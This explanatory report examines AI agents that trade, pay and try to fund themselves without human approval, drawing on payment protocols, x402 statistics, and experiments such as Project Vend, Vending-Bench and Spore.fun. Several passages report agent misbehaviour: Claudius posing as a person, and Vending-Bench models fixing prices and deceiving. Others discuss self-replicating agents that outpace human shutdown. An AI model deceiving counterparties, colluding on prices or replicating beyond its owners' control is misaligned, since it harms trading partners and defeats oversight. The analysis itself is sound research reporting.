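# Autonomous web agents trading without human oversight: selection pressures, risks and controls

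## What is a machine-to-machine economy of web agents?

A machine-to-machine economy of web agents is a set of markets in which AI systems trade with one another for people or firms, while nobody approves the individual deals. The trades can be very ordinary. In December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let copies of its Claude model buy and sell their belongings for a week. An employee named Rowan wanted a bicycle. Rowan's agent posted a request and mentioned a ceiling of $100. An agent acting for a colleague, Celine, offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. Rowan's agent proposed $55, Celine's answered with $65, and that was the price. Neither agent went back to its owner for consent. (A human buyer would probably have kept quiet about the $100.)

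Before trading began, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what manner. Anthropic turned the answers into standing instructions for that person's agent. From then on, a program gave the agents turns at random in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. On each turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a sale. In the version of the market whose deals counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world. The participants were also volunteers and colleagues, so the experiment is good evidence that such trading can work among friendly parties but shows little about how it would work among hostile ones.

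Rowan and Celine are *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf agents act. A *web agent* is an AI system that pursues a task on the web by choosing and carrying out its own steps, whereas in older automation a programmer wrote the steps in advance. In an example from *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a traveller gives a destination, a weekend and a budget, and the agent searches the sites, narrows the options and books a flight. An *agent economy* is a set of linked markets in which AI agents buy from, sell to and hire one another, so a single office marketplace is not yet an economy. This definition is close to that of a "sandbox economy" in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025).

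### Pages for people, interfaces for software

Most websites consist of pages that people read and click. Many also have an application programming interface, or API, through which a program requests data or gives orders in a fixed format. A *hybrid web agent* uses both. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a map service. An agent that only browsed completed 14.8% of the tasks, one that only called APIs completed 29.2%, and a hybrid that could choose between the two at every step completed 38.9%.

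One task shows where the gap comes from. The agent had to count the changes one user had made to a project on GitLab, the code-hosting site. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of changes and scrolled, but that user's entries were far down the list. It reached its limit of 15 steps and answered zero. The API agent fetched the list and counted the user's entries with three lines of code.

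The comparison somewhat favors APIs. GitLab offers 988 of these entry points with good documentation. The copied forum had 31 and no documentation, so Song and colleagues built extra ones and had a language model draft the manual, whereas an agent on the open web has to use the APIs that already exist.

Those scores date from 2024. In the first widely noticed test on WebArena, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks and people completed 78.24%, according to *WebForge* (2026). By February 2025 the best agent had reached 61.7%, according to *AgentBay* (2025). On WebArena-Verified, a revised edition of the benchmark, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 71.6% for the general-purpose model Kimi-K3 and 74% (600 of 812 tasks) for the developer's own model, NorthCUA Pro. Because of the revision, these figures are not exactly comparable with the human 78%. NorthCUA Pro completed 76.3% of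 the tasks on a single site but only 17 of the 48 that span several. The lower figure matters more for trade because a buyer who compares sellers has to use several sites.

Combining interfaces still seems to help with newer models. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Luna both a search service and a browser, and it completed 74.0% of a sample of 100 WebArena-Verified tasks. Browser agents built on the same model averaged 54.7%. This combination differs from the 2024 one, which paired browsing with site APIs. The combined agent also cost about twice as much to run, because it kept reading the same page in two forms and checking one against the other.

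Live sites are harder for web agents than copies of sites. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and checked the results against the web pages that the agents cited. The two best combinations, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 54.55% of tasks, and the pass rate across all runs was 32.30%. One poor component was enough to fail a task, and a frequent fault among the stronger agents was claiming more than the cited page supported. When Huang and colleagues marked the same outputs again 30 days later, the average score had fallen from 68.98% to 61.42% because the web had changed. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports an average of only 21.1% on basic navigation, as judged by people, though an average over several agents is a poor guide to how well the best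 perform. In late 2026, a strong web agent completes about three in four routine tasks on a single site and a little more than half of demanding tasks on the live web.

Some researchers, including Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, use "hybrid" differently, to describe societies in which people and AI systems mix.

### In, on and out of the loop

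A person should check the work of agents that fail this often. A person is *in the loop* when the agent cannot proceed without them. In the system that *AgentBay* describes, the agent hands over the browser whenever a site requires a password, and a person types it and hands control back. Such interventions take 15 to 30 seconds on average. A person is *on the loop* when the agent proceeds by itself but the person watches and can stop it in time. For example, a purchasing manager who monitors an agent's orders on a screen and can cancel any of them before the supplier ships is on the loop.

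Humans are *out of the loop* when nobody approves the agent's individual actions or watches them closely enough to stop them in time. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a developer loads a wallet with digital dollars and the agent spends them on computing power, data and tools as it works.

People are on the loop only if they can intervene as well as watch. Anthropic let its staff follow two versions of the office market on Slack, but nobody could intervene, and one employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

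People are left out of agents' purchases partly because checking a small purchase costs too much relative to its price. Grigera Naón reports figures from Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchain records, on x402, a protocol with which software pays for online services. On one network, Base, x402 had handled only about 1,500 payments by the middle of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 the running total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. These figures count payments, not agents or finished tasks, and the seller may be an ordinary online service with no agent behind it. If a person earning $15 an hour takes 15 seconds to check a payment, the check costs just over six cents, which is most of the price of a ten-cent purchase and more than the price of a five-cent one. Developers therefore set a budget and let the agent spend it. The argument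 doesn't apply to expensive goods such as flights, because the check adds almost nothing to their price.

Speed is a separate problem that hiring more checkers does not solve. Tomašev and colleagues point to high-frequency trading, in which programs respond to market signals in fractions of a second. A common explanation of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden and severe fall in the stock market, is that such programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Tomašev and colleagues think bargaining between personal assistants could have the same problem. If more rounds of negotiation get a better deal, every principal has a reason to want an agent that negotiates faster, and limits then have to be in place before the bargaining starts.

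This is a forecast, and the folding bike example doesn't support it, since the whole negotiation took only a handful of messages. There is no technical barrier to pausing for human review, but competition discourages it, because a buyer who insists on a pause can lose the last hotel room to one who doesn't. A market operator, unlike a single buyer, could impose the same pause on everyone.

### Origin and permeability

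The damage an unsupervised market can do depends on its connections to everything else. Tomašev and colleagues describe agent economies by their origin and permeability. An economy is *intentional* if somebody builds it for a purpose and *emergent* if it grows out of many separate decisions to adopt agents. Its *permeability* is the degree to which it and the human economy affect each other.

Anthropic's experiment provides examples of two combinations. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, all intentionally, but people exchanged the goods from only one run. That run was permeable. For example, one agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and they are now in the company's office. The other three runs were nearly impermeable, because nobody lost money when an agent agreed to an absurd price.

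Agents that spend digital dollars through x402 come close to the emergent and permeable case. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, designed the protocol, but nobody designed the market that has grown up on it, and the money comes from the human economy. An emergent and impermeable economy is harder to find. Tomašev and colleagues say only that some separation might arise by itself if people and agents had practical difficulty dealing with each other. A hypothetical example is agents from several firms starting to settle small debts in computing credits that no shop or bank accepts.

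Completely separating the agent economy from the human one would defeat its purpose, since people need to be able to use what agents buy for them. Tomašev and colleagues want control over the boundary between the two. Along with auctions and other market designs, they consider a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its conversion into ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would not directly hit people's savings. But how permeable the boundary is depends on what firms do collectively, so a firm that restricts its own agents changes little if its competitors let theirs trade with everyone.

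The best-known claim in Tomašev and colleagues' paper is that the present course leads to a vast, accidental and permeable agent economy. The paper assumes this at the outset and does not derive it. Later events support the claim of permeability. The foundation behind x402 started in July 2026 with 40 members, and Grigera Naón lists Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google among them, all firms well established in ordinary commerce. "Accidental" is more doubtful, because setting up a standards body with 40 members is a kind of design, although the body designs how agents pay and not how they behave once they can.

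### Earlier attempts

The idea is much older than language models. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed "agoric" computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would buy processor time and storage from one another at prices that moved with demand, so no central scheduler would have to allocate them. The web later let such programs operate more widely. *From Semantic Web and MAS to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Bliznioukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the history from there through the price-comparison shopping agents of the 1990s and the first common message formats for agents to the Semantic Web, proposed in 2001 by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and his colleagues. In their plan, publishers would attach machine-readable meaning to their pages, and a personal agent could then use this data across sites to do things like arrange a meeting.

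Few of these agents left the laboratory. In 2007 James Hendler, who had spent years on the Semantic Web, asked in an editorial where the intelligent agents were. Petrova and colleagues answer that labelling cost too much, that agreeing on shared vocabularies was too hard at scale, and above all that the agents reasoned too poorly to be worth the trouble. *A Decade in Hindsight* (Ciortea, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) puts equal weight on a lack of practical uses, since programmers connected web services by hand and for a long time that worked well enough. The two accounts are compatible, and language models have eased both problems because they can read pages that nobody labelled and take on errands that nobody programmed. Ciortea and colleagues also quote a reply to Hendler from Peter McBurney and Michael Luck, who held that the most compelling uses of agents would always be in dealings between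 businesses, out of most consumers' sight. The purchases that Grigera Naón describes, in which developers' agents buy computing power, web data and checks on code, fit that prediction better than they fit the vision of 2001.

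## How does one agent find, pay and check another without a person?

Agents can already find and pay one another without a person, but checking what they have bought is much harder. The purchases in an October 2026 demonstration were typical. According to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase* (2026), the marketing agency Hype gave an agent the sample assignment of a campaign for a new protein bar and approved a budget. The agent made nine payments to two companies, buying social media research from AIsa and eight images from Cloudflare.

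In a simplified, invented version of the first purchase, an agency's agent needs to know what people complain about in protein bars, and another agent sells summaries of social media posts for three cents each.

### Permission

The owner first puts $20 in a wallet, a program that holds the keys to digital money, and tells the agent what the money is for. Many systems require nothing more from her. The balance caps her losses, but it doesn't show a seller that she wanted this particular purchase.

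Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) fills that gap with a *payment mandate*, a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy and how much it may spend. In the version Google published in 2025, a person signs the finished basket if they are present, or signs conditions in advance if they will be away, such as "market research, up to $20, this week". Only mandates signed in advance suit trade between machines. A program can verify the signature, but if there is a dispute over whether a summary of complaints counts as market research, somebody has to interpret the mandate and decide.

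Mastercard has a similar system called Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent used it to buy coffee on instructions the customer had recorded beforehand, and that the payment produced a record of what the customer had authorised. The most common payment protocol doesn't require a mandate, so a three-cent purchase can go ahead without one.

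Some designs require a person to approve every purchase. Bitcoinist's *Coinbase's Base Unveils New Infrastructure For AI-Controlled Crypto Wallets* describes a tool that lets an agent propose a transaction, which the user must then approve in a separate window. That is reasonable for moving savings, but it takes more time than a three-cent summary is worth. For such small purchases, the owner sets a budget and leaves the remaining steps to the agent.

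### Finding a seller

An agent can look for sellers in a directory such as Coinbase's Bazaar, which lists services that accept x402 payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the Bazaar in June 2026 and found that its 25,163 listings for Base, the main blockchain for these payments, led to only 811 distinct payment addresses. Two mass producers of near-identical listings accounted for 77% of the catalogue and had earned about $2,234 between them. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 hosts behind the listings, 474 replied with a live request for payment. A buying agent therefore has to expect many dead links, but it can skip them without a person's help.

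An agent can also search a public register. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum family of blockchains, gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* counted 1,684,273 registrations in late October 2026, but only 12% had a readable description. Anyone can register, so an entry is weak evidence of identity. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, notes that declaring who owns an agent's address is voluntary, most participants don't do it, and nobody verifies the declarations.

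Once the agent has found a candidate, it needs to know what the service does and how to ask for it. Two protocols cover this:

- The **Model Context Protocol (MCP)**, which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A server sends the agent a list of its tools, with a plain description of each and the inputs it needs, and the agent calls the one it wants.
- **Agent2Agent (A2A)**, which came from Google, is for cases where the other side is itself an agent and may need time or have questions. The seller publishes an "agent card" that states its skills and where to send work. The buyer sends a task, and the seller can ask for details (which brands, which languages?) before returning a result.

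In both protocols the seller writes the description, and neither protocol tests whether it is true.

The agents could also use A2A messages to haggle, as the agents in Anthropic's office market did over the folding bike. In *AI agents are shopping like never before*, Roberts (2026) expects agents to argue over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents. Haggling over a three-cent price is hardly worth it, since somebody has to pay for the computing that each extra message uses. Ling and colleagues describe fixed prices as the norm. x402 allows variable prices, but only 259 listings offered them, and 185 of those belonged to one address that had never made or received a payment on Base.

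### The payment, message by message

When a web server answers a request, it includes a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402, "Payment Required", was part of the web's standards for decades with almost no use. x402 puts it to work. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* and the documentation of PayAI, a payment service, set out the exchange, which for the summary would go as follows:

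1. The buying agent sends an ordinary web request for the summary.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402. A header (a labelled line attached to the reply) called `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` gives the price, the accepted currency and network, and the address to pay.
3. The buying agent signs an authorisation to move three cents to that address, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. It repeats its request with the authorisation in a header called `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE`.
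4. The server hands the authorisation to a *facilitator*, an outside service that checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The server replies with code 200, which means success. It sends the summary, along with a receipt in a header called `PAYMENT-RESPONSE`.

The buyer needs no account or password with the seller, and no person has to do anything. Cloudflare points out that the facilitator never holds the money. The facilitator also can't redirect the payment, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient. A developer who uses Cloudflare's software can choose to add a human confirmation before the signature.

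Ordinary card payments are too expensive for such small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the payment company Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a three-cent summary, that fee would be about ten times the price. Blockchain payments are cheaper, but Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) estimates that the network fee on Base is still roughly a fifth of a typical payment. The facilitator usually covers this fee.

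The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and Tempo Labs, follows the same pattern of request, price, payment and retry, but uses different headers and also accepts cards and Bitcoin. Its main addition is the *session*, in which an agent authorises a spending limit once and then makes many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each, according to Dune, a data company that sells through MPP. This would help if the agency's agent needed 500 summaries. Mastercard's demonstration did something similar with x402 by letting sellers accept signed vouchers immediately and redeem them later in batches.

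### What the receipt proves

The receipt proves that one address paid another three cents, but not who controls either address. Ling and colleagues point out that the blockchain doesn't record whether the server delivered anything. The seller could have made up the complaints, copied them from a free page or sent an empty file, and the receipt would look the same.

The buying agent can confirm by itself that a file arrived and that the posts cited in it exist. To check whether the summary is fair, it would have to read the posts, which is the work it paid three cents to avoid. If it finds a fault, the basic x402 exchange has no step for a refund.

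Some merchants on Base use escrow, in which a contract holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete. Bitquery counted 168,413 completed escrow payments and 70 refunds in August 2026, and concluded that buyers are keeping what they buy. But refunds would also be rare if hardly any buyers inspected the goods, so these figures are weak evidence of quality.

As a last step, ERC-8004 lets the customer add a rating to a public record attached to the seller's number. Later buyers can consult this record, which gives sellers who want repeat business a reason to be honest. But ASPERN found that 149,311 (89%) of the 167,641 rated agents had exactly one rater. That rater can easily be the seller using another address. ASPERN also found that ten addresses had written 38% of all 817,827 ratings.

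ERC-8004 allows ratings to include proof of payment, but a seller could still fake ratings if that proof were required. It could pay itself from a second wallet and get the money straight back. With the facilitator covering the fee, each fake customer would cost almost nothing.

### How much of this trade is real?

Self-payment is also the main problem with the headline figures for x402. Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis, reports 138 million payments on Base, but this is a count of transfers, and anyone with two wallets can add to it by paying themselves. Three other counts, by Hodge, Bitquery, and Ling and colleagues, have tried to separate trade from other transfers. Only the count by Ling and colleagues comes from academics. Hodge works for TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions, and Bitquery sells blockchain data.

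| Count | Coverage | Total | What remains after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | 15% of payments and 29% of value leave the payer's own group of wallets |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million payments, $52.7 million | $25.6 million resembles commerce, and 0.6% to 7.5% of that resembles agents |
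| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million payments, $2.59 billion | About 2.2 million payments |

Bitquery's dollar total is so much larger because it includes every transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorisation as an x402 payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks like any other such transfer on a blockchain. In Bitquery's count, 88% of the money went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that a known x402 facilitator had submitted.

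They then traced the money by grouping wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, and checked whether each payment left its group. In one case, a single source sent 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to the address of a service called lnpay, and 98% of the money went back to the source.

By this method, 21% of all payments were provably fictitious. Most of these came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group, so they weren't trade between independent parties. Ling and colleagues don't call them fake, because a company that manages wallets for real customers could produce the same pattern in its internal bookkeeping. When they gave the less certain groups the benefit of the doubt, the combined share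 fell from 85% to 72%. They could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent payers to services in Coinbase's directory. The true figure could be as high as $20.3 million, because many recipients are in no directory.

Operators have a reason to inflate the number of payments, because public indexes rank services by it, and facilitators were covering the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that these fees came to about $355,000 for all 136.7 million payments. When the largest facilitator started charging on 1 January 2026, traffic began its largest sustained fall, although some of the big groups of wallets were shutting down at about the same time.

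An ordinary script can follow the same five steps, so even a genuine payment may not come from an AI agent. Hodge's looser test counts any payer that made small payments of varying size as an agent. His stricter test also requires activity over several months and either an entry in a public register or payments to more than one seller. He estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which matches the strict test; the loose test gives about $120,000. At the strict figure, all the agents on x402 together spend less in a month than the 69 Anthropic employees would have traded in three weeks at the pace of their experiment.

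Hodge admits that his tests may miss agents that buy one thing repeatedly at one price. Varied prices are also an imperfect sign that an agent shops around. The largest payer that Bitquery found on Base sent 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices, all to the same address.

Some of the commerce is real. About 1,300 sellers on Base took ten or more payments in July 2026, and Bitquery found that roughly three quarters of them were still trading in August. The median seller earned $2.50 that month. The most direct figures for trade between agents come from ASPERN, which found 413,569 jobs that one agent did for another on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents in total. These figures haven't been checked with the kind of tracing that Ling and colleagues did, so the amount of independent trade may be smaller.

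The evidence for growth is mixed. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* cites Chainalysis figures showing that almost 90% of active wallets now receive new funds within 30 days, up from 70% a year earlier, and that the median wait between funding and first payment has dropped from 73 days to 18 minutes. Chainalysis infers from this that people set up wallets for particular tasks, but a seller funding its own fake customers would also top up their wallets regularly.

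Vendors' totals deserve more suspicion. In July 2026 the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cited 75 million x402 payments in "a recent 30-day period". Ling and colleagues found about 145,500 a day on Base in the first half of the year, or 4.4 million a month, so OpenZeppelin's figure probably dates from the peak in late 2025. In November 2026, according to COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı*, the founder of the payment company t54.ai claimed more than 10 million agent payments on the XRP Ledger, another blockchain. Ling and colleagues did not study that ledger, but they found that on Base less than 1% of the payments in the group of wallets around t54 went to anyone outside the group.

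### Card networks and personal shopping agents

The card companies are now building for the same market. Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 with more than 30 partners and predicted a "superbloom of AI business models". A business gives its agent credentials, lists what it may buy and sets a limit, which the system enforces when the agent pays. By October, when Hype's agent made its nine payments, Mastercard had opened the service to developers for testing but not for commercial use. A pilot in Singapore with Antom, a payment company, followed in November. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive said on the third-quarter investor call that agent commerce was in its "early days" and its volumes were not yet significant.

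Agents that shop for consumers have had more attention. In autumn 2026 personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots reached a mass audience, and Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that this was "a bit of a turning point". These agents mostly buy from ordinary shops, so only part of their buying is trade between agents.

The growth figures start from a very low base. Stripe says that daily spending through its wallet for personal agents rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, but it has not disclosed the sums, Inc. Russia (2026) notes. Inc. Russia also reports that agents placed only about 500 of Uber's roughly 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October. The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will handle the whole purchase for $1.44 billion of American online retail sales in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).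 No independent count yet confirms that forecast.

Most shoppers want to see the order before it goes through. In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited by Digiday, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, and 67% said they were unlikely to. *Mastercard Helps Danske Bank With Denmark-First Agentic Transaction* reports that in PYMNTS's own surveys, people's interest in delegating purchases has fallen even as their use of AI has grown. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

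## Can an agent pay for its own existence?

The agents described so far spend money that an owner put in their wallets. A *self-funding agent* earns enough to pay for the computing and services that keep it running, so it could continue after its owner stopped paying. Several people have tried to build one, but none of the attempts below has produced an agent with a public record of running entirely on its own earnings.

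### Survival and growth

Suppose an agent takes small programming jobs from strangers. Each job pays $40 if the client accepts the work, and the computing costs $30 either way. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, it makes 40*p* − 30 dollars per job on average. Its survival threshold, above which expected income exceeds running costs, is therefore a 75% success rate. At 80% it makes an average of $2 a job, and at 50% it loses an average of $10.

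*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the running costs into model use, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. This waste can considerably raise the success rate an agent needs to break even. If the programming agent gets stuck in loops on the jobs it fails, and spends $45 on each instead of $30, it has to succeed almost 82% of the time.

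Even if an agent makes a profit on average, it also needs enough money to start with. An agent that starts with $50 and has to pay for its computing before the client pays has only $20 left if its first job fails, and can't afford a second. With a success rate of 80%, it has a 61% chance of eventually going broke. If it starts with $200, the chance drops to about 7%. An owner who quietly adds $50 after a bad week can therefore keep an agent from going broke, which is a reason to look for subsidies in any success story.

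A population of agents grows if each one funds more than one copy, on average, before it fails. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections. With an average of 1.2 copies, 100 agents become about 620 after ten generations. With an average of 0.9, they become 35. This threshold is separate from breaking even, because an agent that barely covers its costs can run for years without saving enough for a copy, while one that goes broke within a month may already have funded two copies.

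Qu and colleagues' similar condition is that agents must start new copies faster than people shut them down. If both rates are constant, the average number of copies an agent starts in its lifetime is the copying rate divided by the shutdown rate, so the two conditions agree as long as bankruptcies count as shutdowns.

### Four levels of independence

The idea is older than agents that could do any of this. In 2023 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. The agents it tested at the time managed only the easiest of its tasks. Qu and colleagues break the path to such an agent into four levels:

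1. The agent can browse, run code and call services, but a sponsor supplies the accounts and the money. Stopping it is trivial.
2. The agent holds its own funds and earns at least as much as it costs. It still depends on one host, and whoever shuts down the host stops the agent, however much money it has.
3. The agent can start copies of itself on other hosts, so the loss of one copy doesn't end the line.
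4. The agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change, and no longer needs its developer.

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts for level 4 already exist and only need combining, but their evidence for level 2 is thin. They cite a builder who says his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week before costs, or about ten cents a post. The developer MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work, so an agent earning $200 a week would just about cover that cost.

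They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which the agent Manus had a success rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the programming agent above would earn $1 for every $30 it spent. Models have improved a lot since that test.

### A shop in an office

The best-documented attempt to have an agent earn money took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a copy of Claude run a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon's staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

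Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Overnight on 31 March it began posing as a person, and on the morning of 1 April it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

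A second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius ran on newer models, kept customer records and could see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The new chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, was less useful. It was built on the same model and was meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects the shop may have started to make money despite Cash.

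Even the profitable weeks don't show that Claudius could support itself. It had to check with a person before every purchase, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. People also got it out of trouble, for example when an employee told both agents that a 1958 American law bans the contract they were ready to sign, which was to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. In its two accounts of the shop, Anthropic never mentions charging Claudius for Claude's computing, which is the first cost a self-funding agent would have to meet.

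The shop also depended on customers' goodwill. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom got its own machine with a starting balance of $1,000, and journalists tried to talk it out of its stock. Its agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Anthropic blames many of Claudius's bad deals on Claude's training to be helpful, which led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

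### Simulated profits, real losses

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent also pays $100 for every million tokens (short chunks of text) it writes. Because the agent pays for its own output, the benchmark is a better test of the survival threshold than the office shop.

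In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Earlier that year, Claude Opus 4.6 had led with just over $8,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark* notes that in the first version of the test, from February 2025, every model sometimes broke down over long runs. Later failures look more like excessive trust in suppliers. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before it had a specification for the order, and the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

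Some of the profits came from bad behaviour. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models and was more honest, although it still sometimes fixed prices when it had competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, moved back towards the earlier models' deceptions. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that honesty reduces profits, but a high score doesn't show that an agent could earn the same amount legally.

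The leading models easily exceed the survival threshold in this simulation. However, its customers follow fixed rules for responding to price, season and weather, and the single-agent version has no competitors. Results from real businesses are much worse. By August 2025, Andon's seven real vending machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods, or about $2,000 each, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that these were sales, not profits.

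In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), so the shop has to earn $90,000 a year to cover rent alone. Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon pays the employees itself and that its founders don't expect the shop to be lucrative. They seem to have been right, as the headline of Slashdot's September summary of an SFGate report, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), included the words "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

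Andon's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, had a better start, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But a busy café can still lose money, and Andon provided this one's lease and initial budget.

It is hard for an agent to support itself by running a shop with a long lease. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AI models devise their own real-world businesses and compete to make the most profit. As of early December 2026, eight of these businesses, including Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New companies often lose money at first, so this doesn't prove that the ideas are bad, but it does mean that someone else was covering the losses.

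### Spore.fun: agents with offspring

Spore.fun let agents reproduce as well as earn. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network, which rents out tamper-resistant computing, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied its first months by collecting 17,232 posts by the original agent, tracing transactions and interviewing two of the developers.

Each agent starts by issuing its own meme coin, a digital token that people buy mainly in the hope of selling it for more. It promotes the coin on the social network X and pays for its computing with the money the coin brings in. If the coin's market value reaches $500,000, the agent may have offspring. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down. A child inherits its parent's settings, for example how often to post, with some random changes.

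The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next generation had six members, the one after that had four, and the last had one. The average number of offspring per agent was therefore 2, then 3, then about 0.7, then 0.25, which was above the growth threshold for two generations and then fell well below it. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

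Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced the agents' success more than any trait in their design. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they appeared. The agents didn't sell these buyers a service, so their income depended on people's willingness to bet on a coin. The $500,000 threshold exaggerates an agent's wealth, because market value is the price of a coin multiplied by the number of coins, and few of them could be sold at that price.

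Human developers kept the experiment going too. Trading bots known as snipers watched the agents' wallets and bought up a child agent's coins the moment it launched them, which drove away other buyers and wiped out one generation. The developers rewrote the launch procedure, then rewrote it again because the new version annoyed legitimate buyers. Hu and Rong call this a co-evolutionary arms race, but people wrote the defences, so the episode is poor evidence that the agents could adapt by themselves. The developers could also switch off any agent.

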